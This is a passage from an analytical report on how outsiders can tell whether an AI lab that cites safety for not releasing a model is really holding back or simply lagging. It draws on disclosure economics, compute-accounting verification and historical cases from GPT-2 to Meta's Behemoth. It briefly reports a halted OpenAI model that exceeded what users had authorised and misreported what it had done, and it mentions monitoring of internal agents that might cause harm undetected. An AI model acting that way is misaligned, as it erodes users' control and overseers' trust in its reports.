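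| Unreleased OpenAI model | 0.875 against 0.594 | Scores on BenchCAD 2.0, a test of computer-aided design | FutureSearch |
| OpenAI model in development | 63.7% against 55.0% | Success on a set of tasks called Ironclad | FutureSearch |

These figures measure different things. GPT-4 was still a raw model when its pre-training ended, and OpenAI spent much of the seven months on testing and revision. Q* may have been little more than a promising method when outsiders first heard the name. To solve the official's puzzle, we need the date on which a lab could have released its system, and none of the figures gives it. Sources may also disagree about a single system. Buck and Anders count about one month from the internal deployment of Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic withheld from the public, to the publication of its test results.

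The table is also biased towards short gaps, because it includes only systems that outsiders have learned about. The true average could be much longer.

Buck guesses that a job inside a frontier lab would be worth about as much to him as knowing everything semi-public about AI 2.5 months early, and he reports that lab employees he asked mostly gave similar answers. The figure includes knowledge of safety work and training methods as well as of unreleased models. He and Anders expected competition to keep shortening the delay until one lab pulled clearly ahead and would be free to wait. They wrote before Mills's report, and if her sources are right, the delay may have grown since.

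Scores are harder to turn into months. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, and Anthropic calculated its own version to place Mythos Preview on a trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the company's models had improved by 15.5 points a year, or by 28.8 points a year counting from Claude Opus 4.5. A five-point lead therefore equals almost four months at the slower rate and about two at the faster one. The post also cautions that Anthropic may have optimised its models for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the scores.

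Public comparisons between labs are accurate only if the labs wait equally long before release. Epoch AI compared released models and found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The real distance between the labs is four months plus the closed lab's deployment lag, minus the open lab's. If the closed lab waits five months to release a model and the open lab waits one, the real distance is eight months.

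### Do labs keep finished models in reserve?

Some people speculate that American labs hold trained models back until a rival advances. Mills's sources support the claim that such models exist, but they gave safety as the reason for the delay. Taboga's October 2026 finding that no public evidence confirms the speculation therefore still holds for the claim that labs time their releases to rivals' advances.

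Claude Opus 5 and the new Google models that Taboga mentions may have followed Kimi K3 so quickly by coincidence. If four American labs each launched a notable model every two months on average, at random times, the chance that at least one did so in the week after any given Chinese release would be about 37%. Outsiders would see the same sequence if a lab had no finished model in reserve but sped up work on a nearly finished one when it saw a rival's launch. The useful evidence would be the date Opus 5 passed its final tests. If that was in May, Anthropic held the model back for some reason, but if it was in mid-July, the model was simply ready.

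### Checking what a lab has kept secret

Scher and Thiergart looked for methods that would let governments check each other's compliance with an AI treaty, and many of these would also work on companies. Inspectors would first have to find the chips. They could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, which requires permission but no new technology. Alternatively, servers around the world could send signals to a chip and use its reply times to calculate the farthest it could be from each server. Somebody who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the replies.

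The next step is compute accounting, which checks whether a data centre has enough unexplained chip time for a secret training run. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and a verifier checks parts of it, for example by rerunning some of the declared work on machines that both sides trust. A site the size of Horinger produces about 175 million H100-hours in 90 days. If the verifier can account for 95% of them, fewer than 9 million remain. That is too few for a hidden run that needs 20 million hours but enough for one that needs 5 million, and better algorithms keep lowering the number required. Compute accounting is one of the few methods that could support a claim of inability, but only if the verifier knows about all of the lab's chips.

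Such an accounting would also miss a system the lab had already trained. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the connections between groups of chips, because chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that run a finished model need to send out little more than text. A lab could obey such limits and still use a secret model every day. Inspectors also could not easily tell from a building's power consumption whether its chips were serving customers or the lab's own researchers.

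Far more people observe a released system, and even specialists depend on their observations. In a review of Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, METR (2026) wrote that on the report's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR changed its view because evidence that had appeared since the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including its own test results, indicated that the model could not do research in key areas. Outsiders don't get much of that evidence about a model that stays inside the company.

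To test a secret model directly, a verifier must know that it is the one the lab uses, and the lab must know that the verifier will not steal it. Scher and Thiergart suggest secure areas inside chips that run only code both sides have approved. A mutually trusted AI system could also examine the model and report only the agreed answer. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the methods they surveyed would need years of research.

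METR's own proposal instead relies on developers helping it produce regular public evidence about incidents involving internal agents, whether those agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up research. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a possible government-run project, would require reports even if no model is released. They would be due at regular intervals, whenever a model shows a listed capability, and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set amount.

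Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protections to work for a wide range of claims, and neither needs new hardware. Employees can also report events that leave no trace outside the company, such as a failed training run that the lab has little reason to publish.

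## How can a lab that lags behind pass for one that holds back?

Suppose the silent rival's training run did collapse in March, and in July a journalist asks why the company has nothing to match the leader. Its managers could admit the failure, or they could say that the company releases a system only when it is satisfied that the system is safe. That statement may be true, but it lets the journalist assume that the company has a system it is holding back.

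### What a lagging lab gains

A lab's managers have to please both investors and governments. In September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. Saying that it is holding back a powerful system helps a lab with both audiences, because investors hear that it has the system and officials hear that it is careful, whereas admitting that a training run failed helps with neither.

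A reputation for caution can also hurt a lab. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* warns that if OpenAI released a stronger chatbot, analysts could consider Anthropic slow and too safe. But a lagging lab will look slow whatever it says. Investors can still hope that a lab they think too safe will soon change its policy, whereas a lab that cannot build the system needs more chips or better ideas.

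Recruits also care why a lab is behind. Fortune (2026), covering a resignation from Anthropic, quoted the remark that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A lab that has fallen behind needs experienced people to catch up, and many of them would rather join a company that seems principled than one that is merely losing.

The lab also gains time. Officials who believe it restrains itself have less reason to regulate it, and customers may wait for the system they think it has. The leading lab may even slow down if its managers take the lagging lab's talk of danger as a sign that it held back a system it could have released.

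Motives like these don't show that any particular lab has acted on them, and nobody has to lie.

A lab that lags behind can easily claim to be holding back because outsiders can't check. Developers know how their models performed on internal tests and what safety problems arose, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they keep much of this private. When OpenAI halted a model's roll-out in September 2026, Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, welcomed the decision but said people need a way to determine how companies make such choices (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). Some critics dismiss warnings from labs as hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing", though Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that such a warning may rest on models the public has not yet seen.

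A company's statements carry more legal risk when it sells shares. According to the website The State of AI, existential risk was "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" until the company had to describe it in a securities filing that its officers and directors sign. A company that falsely claims in such a filing to have a finished system risks being sued. The managers' sentence to the journalist doesn't carry that risk, because it contains no claim about what the company has.

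### Why silence should give a laggard away

An old argument in economics implies that a lab that lags behind should not be able to pass for one that holds back. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller knows how many apples are inside. The seller can't lie, because the buyer will count them later, but may say nothing, or only that there are "at least three". If the seller says nothing, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples would have earned more by mentioning them. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

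Paul Milgrom made the same argument that year, and economists call it unravelling. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains that the firm with the best news discloses it, which leaves the firm with the next best news at the top of the silent group, and so on down. Suppose firms' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and any firm can prove its quality for free. If all of them stay silent, buyers assume each one is average, at 0.5, so every firm above 0.5 gains by disclosing. The remaining silent firms then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 disclose, and the average falls to 0.125. This continues until only the worst firm has no reason to disclose.

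By this argument, a lab with a strong unreleased system will find a way to show it, and outsiders should assume the worst about a lab that doesn't. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they disclose, observes that high test results help them sell models, while reports of risk may expose them to lawsuits. Companies scored only 32% on disclosing risks. So a lab that says it has a powerful system but publishes no evidence of it is withholding the kind of news that labs most like to publish.

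### Why silence survives

In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers often keep quiet about information that would change their company's share price. He answered that investors may not know whether the manager has any. A manager who has none can't prove it, so one with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended Dye's model.

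Each of its terms has a rough counterpart at an AI lab:

| In the model | At an AI lab |
|---|---|
| Quality, from 0 to 1 | How strong the lab's best unreleased system is, with 1 the strongest anywhere |
| Something to show | A working system, and evidence of its abilities that outsiders can check |
| Nothing to show | A training run still in progress, or a system that nobody has tested yet |
| Showing | Demonstration without release, such as a published proof or an outside test |
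| The price that buyers offer | What investors, recruits and officials think of the lab |

Let p be the chance that a firm has nothing to show. Such firms are average on the whole, so their expected quality is 0.5. Firms that do have something to show will show it only if their quality is above some cutoff, T. A share (1 − p)T of all firms is therefore hiding something, with an average quality of T/2, and outsiders who meet silence should estimate the firm's quality as

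[p × 0.5 + (1 − p) × T²/2] / [p + (1 − p) × T]

A firm exactly at the cutoff does equally well by showing and by hiding, so this estimate must equal T. Solving the equation gives

T = √p / (1 + √p)

If half the firms have something to show, p is 0.5, and those of them below 0.41 stay silent. If nine in ten do, p is 0.1, and the cutoff falls to 0.24. As p approaches zero, so does the cutoff, and we get Grossman's result again.

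Some silent firms are hiding a poor result, and the rest have no result to disclose. When half of all firms have a result, 29% of the silent ones are hiding it, and when nine in ten do, the share rises to 68%. Better knowledge of which labs have working systems, from the kinds of evidence in the previous section, would therefore leave fewer labs silent and make each remaining silence stronger evidence of a poor result.

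The translation to labs is weakest in the row for labs with nothing to show. The model assumes these firms are average, so a weak firm gains by being mistaken for one of them. If outsiders thought a lab with nothing to show simply had no system, they would rate it 0, and silence would unravel as before. A lagging lab needs people to believe that some silent labs have respectable reasons. Suppose half of the labs can't show anything, and outsiders believe these labs average 0.9 because their systems are too dangerous to display. The cutoff then rises from 0.41 to 0.67. If outsiders believe they average only 0.2, it falls to 0.18. Each strong lab that stays silent for a good reason therefore makes it easier for weak labs to stay silent without being recognized as weak.

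A lab can also try to explain its silence. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) analyses a firm that offers investors its own interpretation of why it has shown nothing. Investors can accept the interpretation only if it is still true when every firm that would gain from sending the message does so. Every silent lab gains if outsiders think it is withholding a brilliant system. Labs that lag behind will make that claim as readily as any other, so the claim alone should change nobody's mind.

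### The demonstration test

This suggests a test. If a lab claims restraint and could cheaply demonstrate its system, but does not, outsiders should suspect that it lags.

Suppose the official thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab claiming restraint has a frontier system. If labs with such a system demonstrate it 80% of the time when doing so has few drawbacks, the lack of a demonstration lowers that chance to 17%. If demonstrating has serious drawbacks and they do it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 44%. The test is therefore only as reliable as the official's estimate of those drawbacks.

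A claim of restraint shows that the lab wants people to believe it has a system to withhold, whereas a lab that has claimed nothing may just be secretive. Some of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* thought that any developer would lose too much by withholding capabilities while its competitors were selling theirs. If they are right, a lab that claims restraint after the leader has launched needs better evidence than one that claims it beforehand.

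A lab that is holding back a system can offer evidence of it without showing it to everyone. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers report the capabilities of their internal models, and that those worried about revealing strategy give details of a model's family to auditors and regulators first and publish them after a short delay. A lab could also invite an evaluator such as METR to confirm in one sentence that the system exists and roughly matches the leader's. A lab that refuses even this limited check has a harder time explaining why.

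Outsiders should also check the date of a demonstration, because a lab that keeps citing one from last year has shown only that it was strong then. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) studies sellers whose information is accurate but may be out of date. When proving the information's age costs money, sellers with fresh information pay to prove it, while those with old information stay silent.

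A rumour can lead a lab to reveal a result it had withheld. With the cutoff at 0.41, a lab whose system is worth 0.3 stays silent. If investors then hear that its training run failed and value it at 0.2, the lab gains by showing the system. Jung and Kwon point out that outsiders can conclude from this that the managers had been withholding information. If the lab had claimed restraint, a modest demonstration at that point strongly suggests that it had nothing better, because it would have shown a better system if it had one.

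### Why strong labs stay silent too

The main objection to the test is that demonstrations usually have drawbacks for the lab, one of which is that they may help rivals. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, distinguishes news that is good only for the firm, which discourages competitors, from news that is good for the whole industry, which attracts them. A striking result from an unreleased system usually has both effects. It shows that the lab is ahead, but also that the result is achievable, which may persuade a rival's board to pay for a larger training run.

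A demonstration also shows spies and thieves that the weights are worth stealing, and it may prompt regulators to act. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic's two strongest models offline, for nearly three weeks according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Afterward, the analyst David Linthicum spoke to Fortune (2026) of a "chilling effect" on research, and the article suggested that OpenAI might think twice before shipping its next model. That order concerned released models, but a lab that fears a similar one has a reason not to advertise what it is building. The audiences that reward a vague claim of restraint may also disagree about a demonstration, since a display of hacking ability that pleases investors also reaches officials who may want to ban the model. The subtitle of the CLS article describes this situation as non-disclosure "When the Audience's Preferences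 are Uncertain".

Evidence of a dangerous capability can be dangerous to publish. The most convincing proof that a system can break into well-protected networks would be a list of the flaws it found, but the lab can't publish that list until someone has fixed them.

Bertomeu and colleagues give an equation for firms that may have nothing to show and also face a fixed cost of showing. The table applies it to the same example, with a cost of 0.2, which is a fifth of the range from the worst quality to the best.

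| Firms with something to show | Cutoff if showing is free | Cutoff if showing costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.40 |
| Nine in ten | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Half | 0.41 | 0.63 |

When showing a system doesn't lower a lab's payoff, the cutoff below which labs hide their systems never exceeds 0.5, so no lab hides an above-average one. If showing lowers the payoff by 0.2 and half the labs have something to show, about 8% of silent labs have an above-average system, so the test still works fairly well.

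Silence is a less reliable sign of weakness if demonstrations are harmful mainly when the strongest labs give them, as they would be if danger rises with capability. Suppose every lab has a system, and everyone knows it, but the top fifth of systems are too dangerous to demonstrate at all. On a capability scale from 0 to 1, labs between 0.43 and 0.8 show what they have, while those below 0.43 and those in the top fifth stay silent. A silent lab then has a 32% chance of being among the strongest and a 68% chance of being among the weakest, and outsiders who can't tell which will rate every silent lab at 0.43. Smith cites a 1990 model by Wagenhofer with a similar result, in which firms disclose only moderate values because very good news would provoke someone into harming them.

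Bertomeu and colleagues model a firm with nothing to disclose as one whose disclosure cost is infinite. When they fitted the model to companies' earnings forecasts, they found that disclosure costs were high on average and varied widely between firms, which suggests that differences in cost matter in ordinary business too.

Some strong labs also have more mundane reasons for not releasing a good system, and no particular wish to prove that they have one. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its staff were making heavy use of an unreleased "Model 2", and told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions that it never intends to release.

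A lagging lab can also pass for one that holds back because audiences are less suspicious of silence than theory predicts. Big Think describes an experiment in which players could reveal a number or hide it while their opponents guessed. In theory, the opponents should have assumed the worst about hidden numbers, but their average guess was above two, so players with poor numbers benefited from hiding them. The researchers concluded that markets may not close the information gap unless buyers get fast and precise feedback about their mistakes. The minister in the puzzle may never get such feedback about whether the rival had a system in July.

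### When a strong lab calls a shortage caution

A lab that has finished a frontier system but has too few chips to serve it can also claim that the system is not yet safe enough to release. Admitting the shortage would worry customers who need a reliable supplier and show competitors where the lab is weak. *Sam Altman Says Demand For ChatGPT's New Sol Model is Surging* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI faced questions about its capacity within a week of broadly releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. A lab that expected such questions might prefer to talk about safety.

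The strongest systems create the worst computing shortages because they use so much computing on each task. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, looked at one research run at Anthropic in which an unreleased model produced 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. That is about $1,250 of computing at the highest list price of models then on sale, or about $3,900 at the price Anthropic charged for an earlier restricted model. A subscriber who uses a $200 monthly plan to its limit gets roughly $2,500 of computing a month. Nobody outside knows the model's real cost, but on the higher figure a single run would use more than a month's allowance. A lab could therefore be able to build such a system but unable to sell it on its existing plans.

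Often both commercial and safety reasons apply. A system can be expensive to serve and also dangerous, and managers who know both will tend to announce the reason that sounds better. A single fault can also be both a safety problem and a commercial one. The model that OpenAI halted in September had trouble staying within what users had authorised and reporting accurately what it had done. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, told the Science Media Centre that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Such a car is dangerous, and few people would buy it.

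When a lab lacks both the safeguards and the chips to release a system, its caution delays the release only if the safeguards take longer. Suppose the chips will arrive in October and the safeguards will be ready in December. The lab could not have served customers before October anyway, so only the last two months of the delay are restraint. If the chips will not arrive until February, caution does not delay the release at all. The lab's managers may be sincere about the danger in either case. But a competitor who hears them cite safety in September learns less than it might seem about how seriously they take it, because the lab is not yet giving up any sales.

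Outsiders can sometimes tell afterwards whether a lab lacked chips or was holding back. If it releases the system within days of opening a new data centre, with the same safeguards as before, it was probably waiting for chips. If the data centre is running and the lab still doesn't release the system, its safety explanation is more credible, though by then its managers may have found a more profitable use for the chips.

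## What did earlier cases turn out to be?

Years after a lab fails to release a system, former staff talk, competitors build something similar and archives open, so outsiders can compare what the lab said with what was happening inside it. They can do this, at least in part, for six AI cases between 2019 and 2025 and for the German physicists who did not build an atomic bomb in the Second World War.

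### GPT-2 (2019)

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of mostly coherent text. At the time, AI researchers expected one another to publish trained models along with their papers, but OpenAI released only a version about a twelfth of the size. It wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that some other researchers could reproduce the model.

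Many researchers were unimpressed. François Chollet, creator of the Keras neural network library, was among those who called the decision a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton, quoted in TechTalks' *Why OpenAI’s fake news warnings are a bit overblown* (2019), thought any of tens of equally strong labs might have produced such a result within a month or two. EFF, a digital rights group, agreed that the risks deserved debate but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

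Nobody doubted that OpenAI had the model, so withholding it was restraint. The open questions were why OpenAI held it back and how long doing so would matter. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford dissertation based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, traces what other groups did when they built similar models in 2019.

| Group | What it built | What it did | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
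| Hugging Face, a start-up | Its own GPT-2 model, by May | Withheld the larger sizes until OpenAI released them | Thought it unfair to OpenAI to go first, and expected a release soon |
| University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI | Grover, a similar model specialised in news articles, in May | Withheld the largest size until September, but gave it to researchers who asked | The lead author was not worried about it, but did not want to upset people who were |
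| Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich | A model of the same size, in June | Withheld it | Wanted to support a norm of letting labs take their time |
| AI21, an Israeli company | A model similar to GPT-2 | Released only a size that matched what was already public | Respect for colleagues, though it thought the danger overstated |
| NVIDIA, the chipmaker | A model with 8.3 billion parameters, in August | Published the code but not the model | To avoid bad publicity, according to a senior OpenAI employee |
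| Two graduate students at Brown University | A model of the same size, in August | Released it | Thought many others could do the same, and that defenders needed such models |
| Salesforce, a software company | A model with 1.6 billion parameters, in September | Released it | Wanted others to be able to check and study it |

In August 2019 OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet released a full-size model. As far as Shevlane's interviews reveal, none of the five groups in the table that held back did so mainly because they thought such models too dangerous. They were following OpenAI, so their decisions gave an outsider little evidence of danger beyond OpenAI's own judgement.

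Leahy turned out not to have a model comparable to GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he announced that he would release his model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. For a few days, both he and the outside world were wrong about what he could release, until OpenAI helped him find mistakes in his tests. According to his *Addendum*, his model scored 43.79 on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better, compared with 18.67 for GPT-2.

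The Brown students published their model on 22 August, just over six months after OpenAI's announcement. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimate in *OpenGPT-2* that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. The whole project used about ten times that amount, all donated by Google, and the students say most of it was wasted. Shevlane estimates that OpenAI's decision kept a model of this quality out of malicious hands for about four to seven months. The delay was longer than Lipton expected, partly because several groups that could have released a model chose not to.

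Shevlane's interviews also partly support the sceptics' view of OpenAI's motives. The company did want attention, though mainly for an argument about publishing. Staff were sincerely worried, and one senior employee remembered colleagues saying that the model should not be released before the 2018 US midterm elections. But the same employee said that withholding it was also "a symbolic thing", meant to start changing publication habits before more dangerous systems arrived. OpenAI had also noticed that Google was discussing similar technology, and wanted to frame the subject before Google did.

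OpenAI released the full model in November 2019. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported that OpenAI had monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse. They thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted much of the discussion. Clark (2024), who had run OpenAI's policy team before leaving the company, wrote in *Import AI 375* that all the harms on OpenAI's list did happen, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later. He also thought OpenAI had done too few experiments to support its warnings, and suspected that holding the model back had provoked some of the replications.

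Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released all of GPT-2 in February. Solaiman and colleagues could not rule out misuse by states or skilled criminals, because such groups do not plan on public forums. They also knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

### Google's chatbots (2020 to 2022)

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in January 2020. It had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 8.5 times as much data as GPT-2. Google paid people to judge whether each reply made sense and was specific to what had gone before. Meena scored 79% on the combined measure, and human speakers scored 86%. Adiwardana and Luong (2020), in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, wrote that Google was not releasing a public demonstration because of safety and bias challenges, but might share the model in the coming months. Google did not share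 it. It presented a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, and in 2022 let some members of the public try LaMDA in a few narrow demonstrations.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, some of Google's own employees criticized its caution. At a company meeting that December, they worried that Google was falling behind even though it had similar technology, according to 9to5Google (2022). One asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, answered that it had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation, according to Entrepreneur.

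Dean was speaking to worried employees a few weeks after a rival's success, when caution was a more comfortable explanation than slowness. But others have given similar accounts. Iulia Turc, a former engineer at Google Research, has said that ethical concerns were the main reason Google did not release LaMDA, and that Turc's managers were sincerely worried about misuse.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin was much less flattering about the company in a talk at Stanford in December 2025, which the university published as *Google Origins and AI Futures*. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes him as saying that Google "for sure messed up". He said it had invested too little in the technology and had been "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things. His account deserves more weight than Dean's because he was admitting a mistake. He described both restraint, from fear of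 embarrassment, and inability, from too little investment.

In March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to people in the United States and Britain through a waiting list. So in late 2022 it could have released a chatbot within four months, and it probably could have done so well before that. But Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA, which Google chose because it needed less computing power and could serve more people. Users found Bard weaker than ChatGPT, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, compared it to a souped-up Honda Civic racing against more powerful cars. Google also had reason to worry about its reputation. In February 2023, its parent company lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after an advertisement for Bard contained a factual error.

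Outsiders still don't know whether Google could have served a chatbot as good as ChatGPT to millions of people in 2021 or 2022, or how much it feared that a chatbot would reduce its search advertising revenue. Nobody would have wanted to mention that fear in a paper about safety and bias.

### The first Claude (2022)

In March 2023, in a statement of its views on AI safety, Anthropic first disclosed that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers that same month, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

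Anthropic's research papers support its claim that it had an assistant before ChatGPT. In April 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, it published a study of how to train a helpful and harmless assistant, with models of up to 52 billion parameters. This evidence matters because Anthropic made the claim more than three months after ChatGPT came out, when it had an obvious interest in being believed. In 2024 Dario Amodei told *Time* magazine that he had feared a release would set off a race between labs.

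So Anthropic probably did show restraint, but its silence was better evidence of its view of competition than of the harm a chatbot might do. Its reason for restraint also weakened once OpenAI had started the race, because Anthropic then had much less to gain by staying out. A competitor who knew about Claude in the summer of 2022 would have been wrong to take its absence as a sign that chatbots were dangerous to the public.

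Outsiders can't say how the 2022 version of Claude compared with ChatGPT because no independent tester evaluated it at the time. Anthropic was about a year old and could hardly have served the tens of millions of people who tried ChatGPT in its first months. But it could have sold access to a few companies, so it was able to release Claude under this report's definition.

### The missing Llama 2 (2023)

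Meta released Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 18 July 2023. The accompanying paper also included results for a 34-billion-parameter version, but Meta said in a footnote that it was delaying that model's release because there had not been enough time for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults).

Users who wanted a model of that size, which suited a single powerful graphics card, looked for another explanation and found some support for one in the paper. In one chart, the 34-billion-parameter chat model appeared to give unsafe answers more often than the other sizes, including the larger one. That fits Meta's explanation, but it also fits a training fault that Meta did not think worth fixing.

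Five weeks later Meta released Code Llama, a set of programming models. One had 34 billion parameters, and Meta had made it by training the unreleased Llama 2 model of that size further on computer code. So the underlying model was good enough to build on, and Meta considered at least one model derived from it safe enough to publish. Meta never released the general version, and it moved on to Llama 3 in April 2024.

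Meta could have uploaded the model at any time, so this was restraint. The reason given in the footnote probably explains the first few weeks of delay. Nobody outside Meta knows whether it later finished the testing and disliked the results, or lost interest. A lab can explain a delay and then cancel the release without explanation, and people may go on citing the original reason.

### OpenAI's open-weight model (2025)

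In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was preparing its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. It had postponed the launch in June, when Sam Altman said the research team had done something unexpected and impressive that was worth waiting for. On 11 July, a week before the new date, Altman announced another delay. He wrote that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and that nobody could take the weights back once they were out.

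On the same day, Moonshot released Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters that beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests. Some observers suspected that OpenAI did not want to launch a model that would look weak beside it.

OpenAI released two models, the larger called gpt-oss-120b, on 5 August, 25 days after the announcement. It also published a study in which its own researchers had trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. Even then, the model did not reach the "High" threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The stated reason called for this sort of test, which takes time. K2 had also been public for only hours when Altman wrote, so OpenAI had little time for a considered reaction, although it may have heard about K2 earlier.

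The dates do not rule out a second motive. OpenAI said that training the larger model took about 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which 20,000 chips could complete in less than five days. In principle, it therefore had time to improve the model during the delay. Outsiders would need the dates of the safety tests and the final training run to know whether it did.

### Behemoth (2025)

Meta announced Behemoth on 5 April 2025 as the largest model in its Llama 4 family, with nearly two trillion parameters. It was still in training, but Meta claimed it already beat the best models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on several science and mathematics tests. People were sceptical almost at once, because Meta had reached a high place in a popular ranking with a specially tuned version of a smaller Llama 4 model, not the version it released to the public.

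In May *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had pushed Behemoth's release back from April to June and then to the autumn or later. Engineers were struggling to improve the model, and staff wondered whether it was enough of an advance to justify a release. In July *The New York Times* reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but had delayed it because it performed poorly in internal tests, and that senior staff were discussing whether to abandon it. Meta had not released it by the end of the year.

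These accounts rest on anonymous sources, but Meta's spending supports them. In June Meta paid about $14 billion for almost half of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new AI laboratory. It then offered researchers at rival labs very large sums to join. A company with a frontier system in reserve would have had much less reason to spend this way.

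Meta never said it was withholding Behemoth for safety. But on 30 July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a public letter about superintelligence that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. Someone who had missed the press reports could easily have concluded from the letter that Behemoth was too dangerous to release. Meta has not published the internal test results, so it is hard to tell how far short the model fell.

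### The German atomic bomb

German scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the German army started a uranium project the next year. Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, became its leading theorist. When the war ended, the project had not even produced a working reactor. Joseph Rotblat and his colleagues had started work on a bomb in Britain partly because they could not see from outside how the German project was going.

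After the war, Heisenberg wrote that circumstances had spared German physicists the decision whether to build a bomb. Robert Jungk's popular history *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1956) went further and suggested that they held back for reasons of conscience. Samuel Goudsmit, a physicist who led the scientific side of the Allied mission to find out what the Germans knew, thought they failed because they misunderstood the problem and because the Nazi state had damaged German science.

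Much better evidence already existed, but it was secret. From July 1945 to January 1946 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and recorded their conversations with hidden microphones. The prisoners do not seem to have suspected much. When one of them wondered about microphones, Heisenberg laughed and said the British were too old-fashioned for that. The British government released the transcripts in 1992.

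On the evening of 6 August 1945 the prisoners heard that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. Heisenberg did not believe it at first. Otto Hahn, who had discovered fission with Fritz Strassmann, told his colleagues that if the Americans had a uranium bomb, they were all "second-raters". Within hours, the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that the Germans had not built a bomb because, on principle, they had not wanted to. Hahn said he didn't believe that. Heisenberg gave a more practical reason, saying that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the moral courage to ask the government for 120,000 men.

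The transcripts also record what Heisenberg knew. That night he explained to Hahn why a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235, which is far too much. Hahn objected that Heisenberg used to say 50 kilograms, which is close to the correct figure. A week later, Heisenberg gave the others a lecture with a much better calculation. If he had already worked out the answer and kept it secret, he would hardly have needed to correct himself. But an army report of February 1942 had estimated 10 to 100 kilograms, so somebody in the project had a reasonable figure.

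Max von Laue, another of the prisoners, wrote in a 1959 letter that the group had settled on a version of events at Farm Hall, with Weizsäcker leading the discussions. He did not remember anyone raising an ethical point of view.

In 2002 Niels Bohr's family released letters that he had drafted to Heisenberg after reading Jungk's book but never sent. They concern Heisenberg's visit to occupied Copenhagen in September 1941. Heisenberg later said that he had wanted to discuss whether physicists should work on atomic weapons at all. Bohr remembered him as convinced that Germany would win the war, and as giving the impression that Germany, under his leadership, was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons. The letters count against the story of quiet resistance, though Bohr wrote them about 16 years after the conversation.

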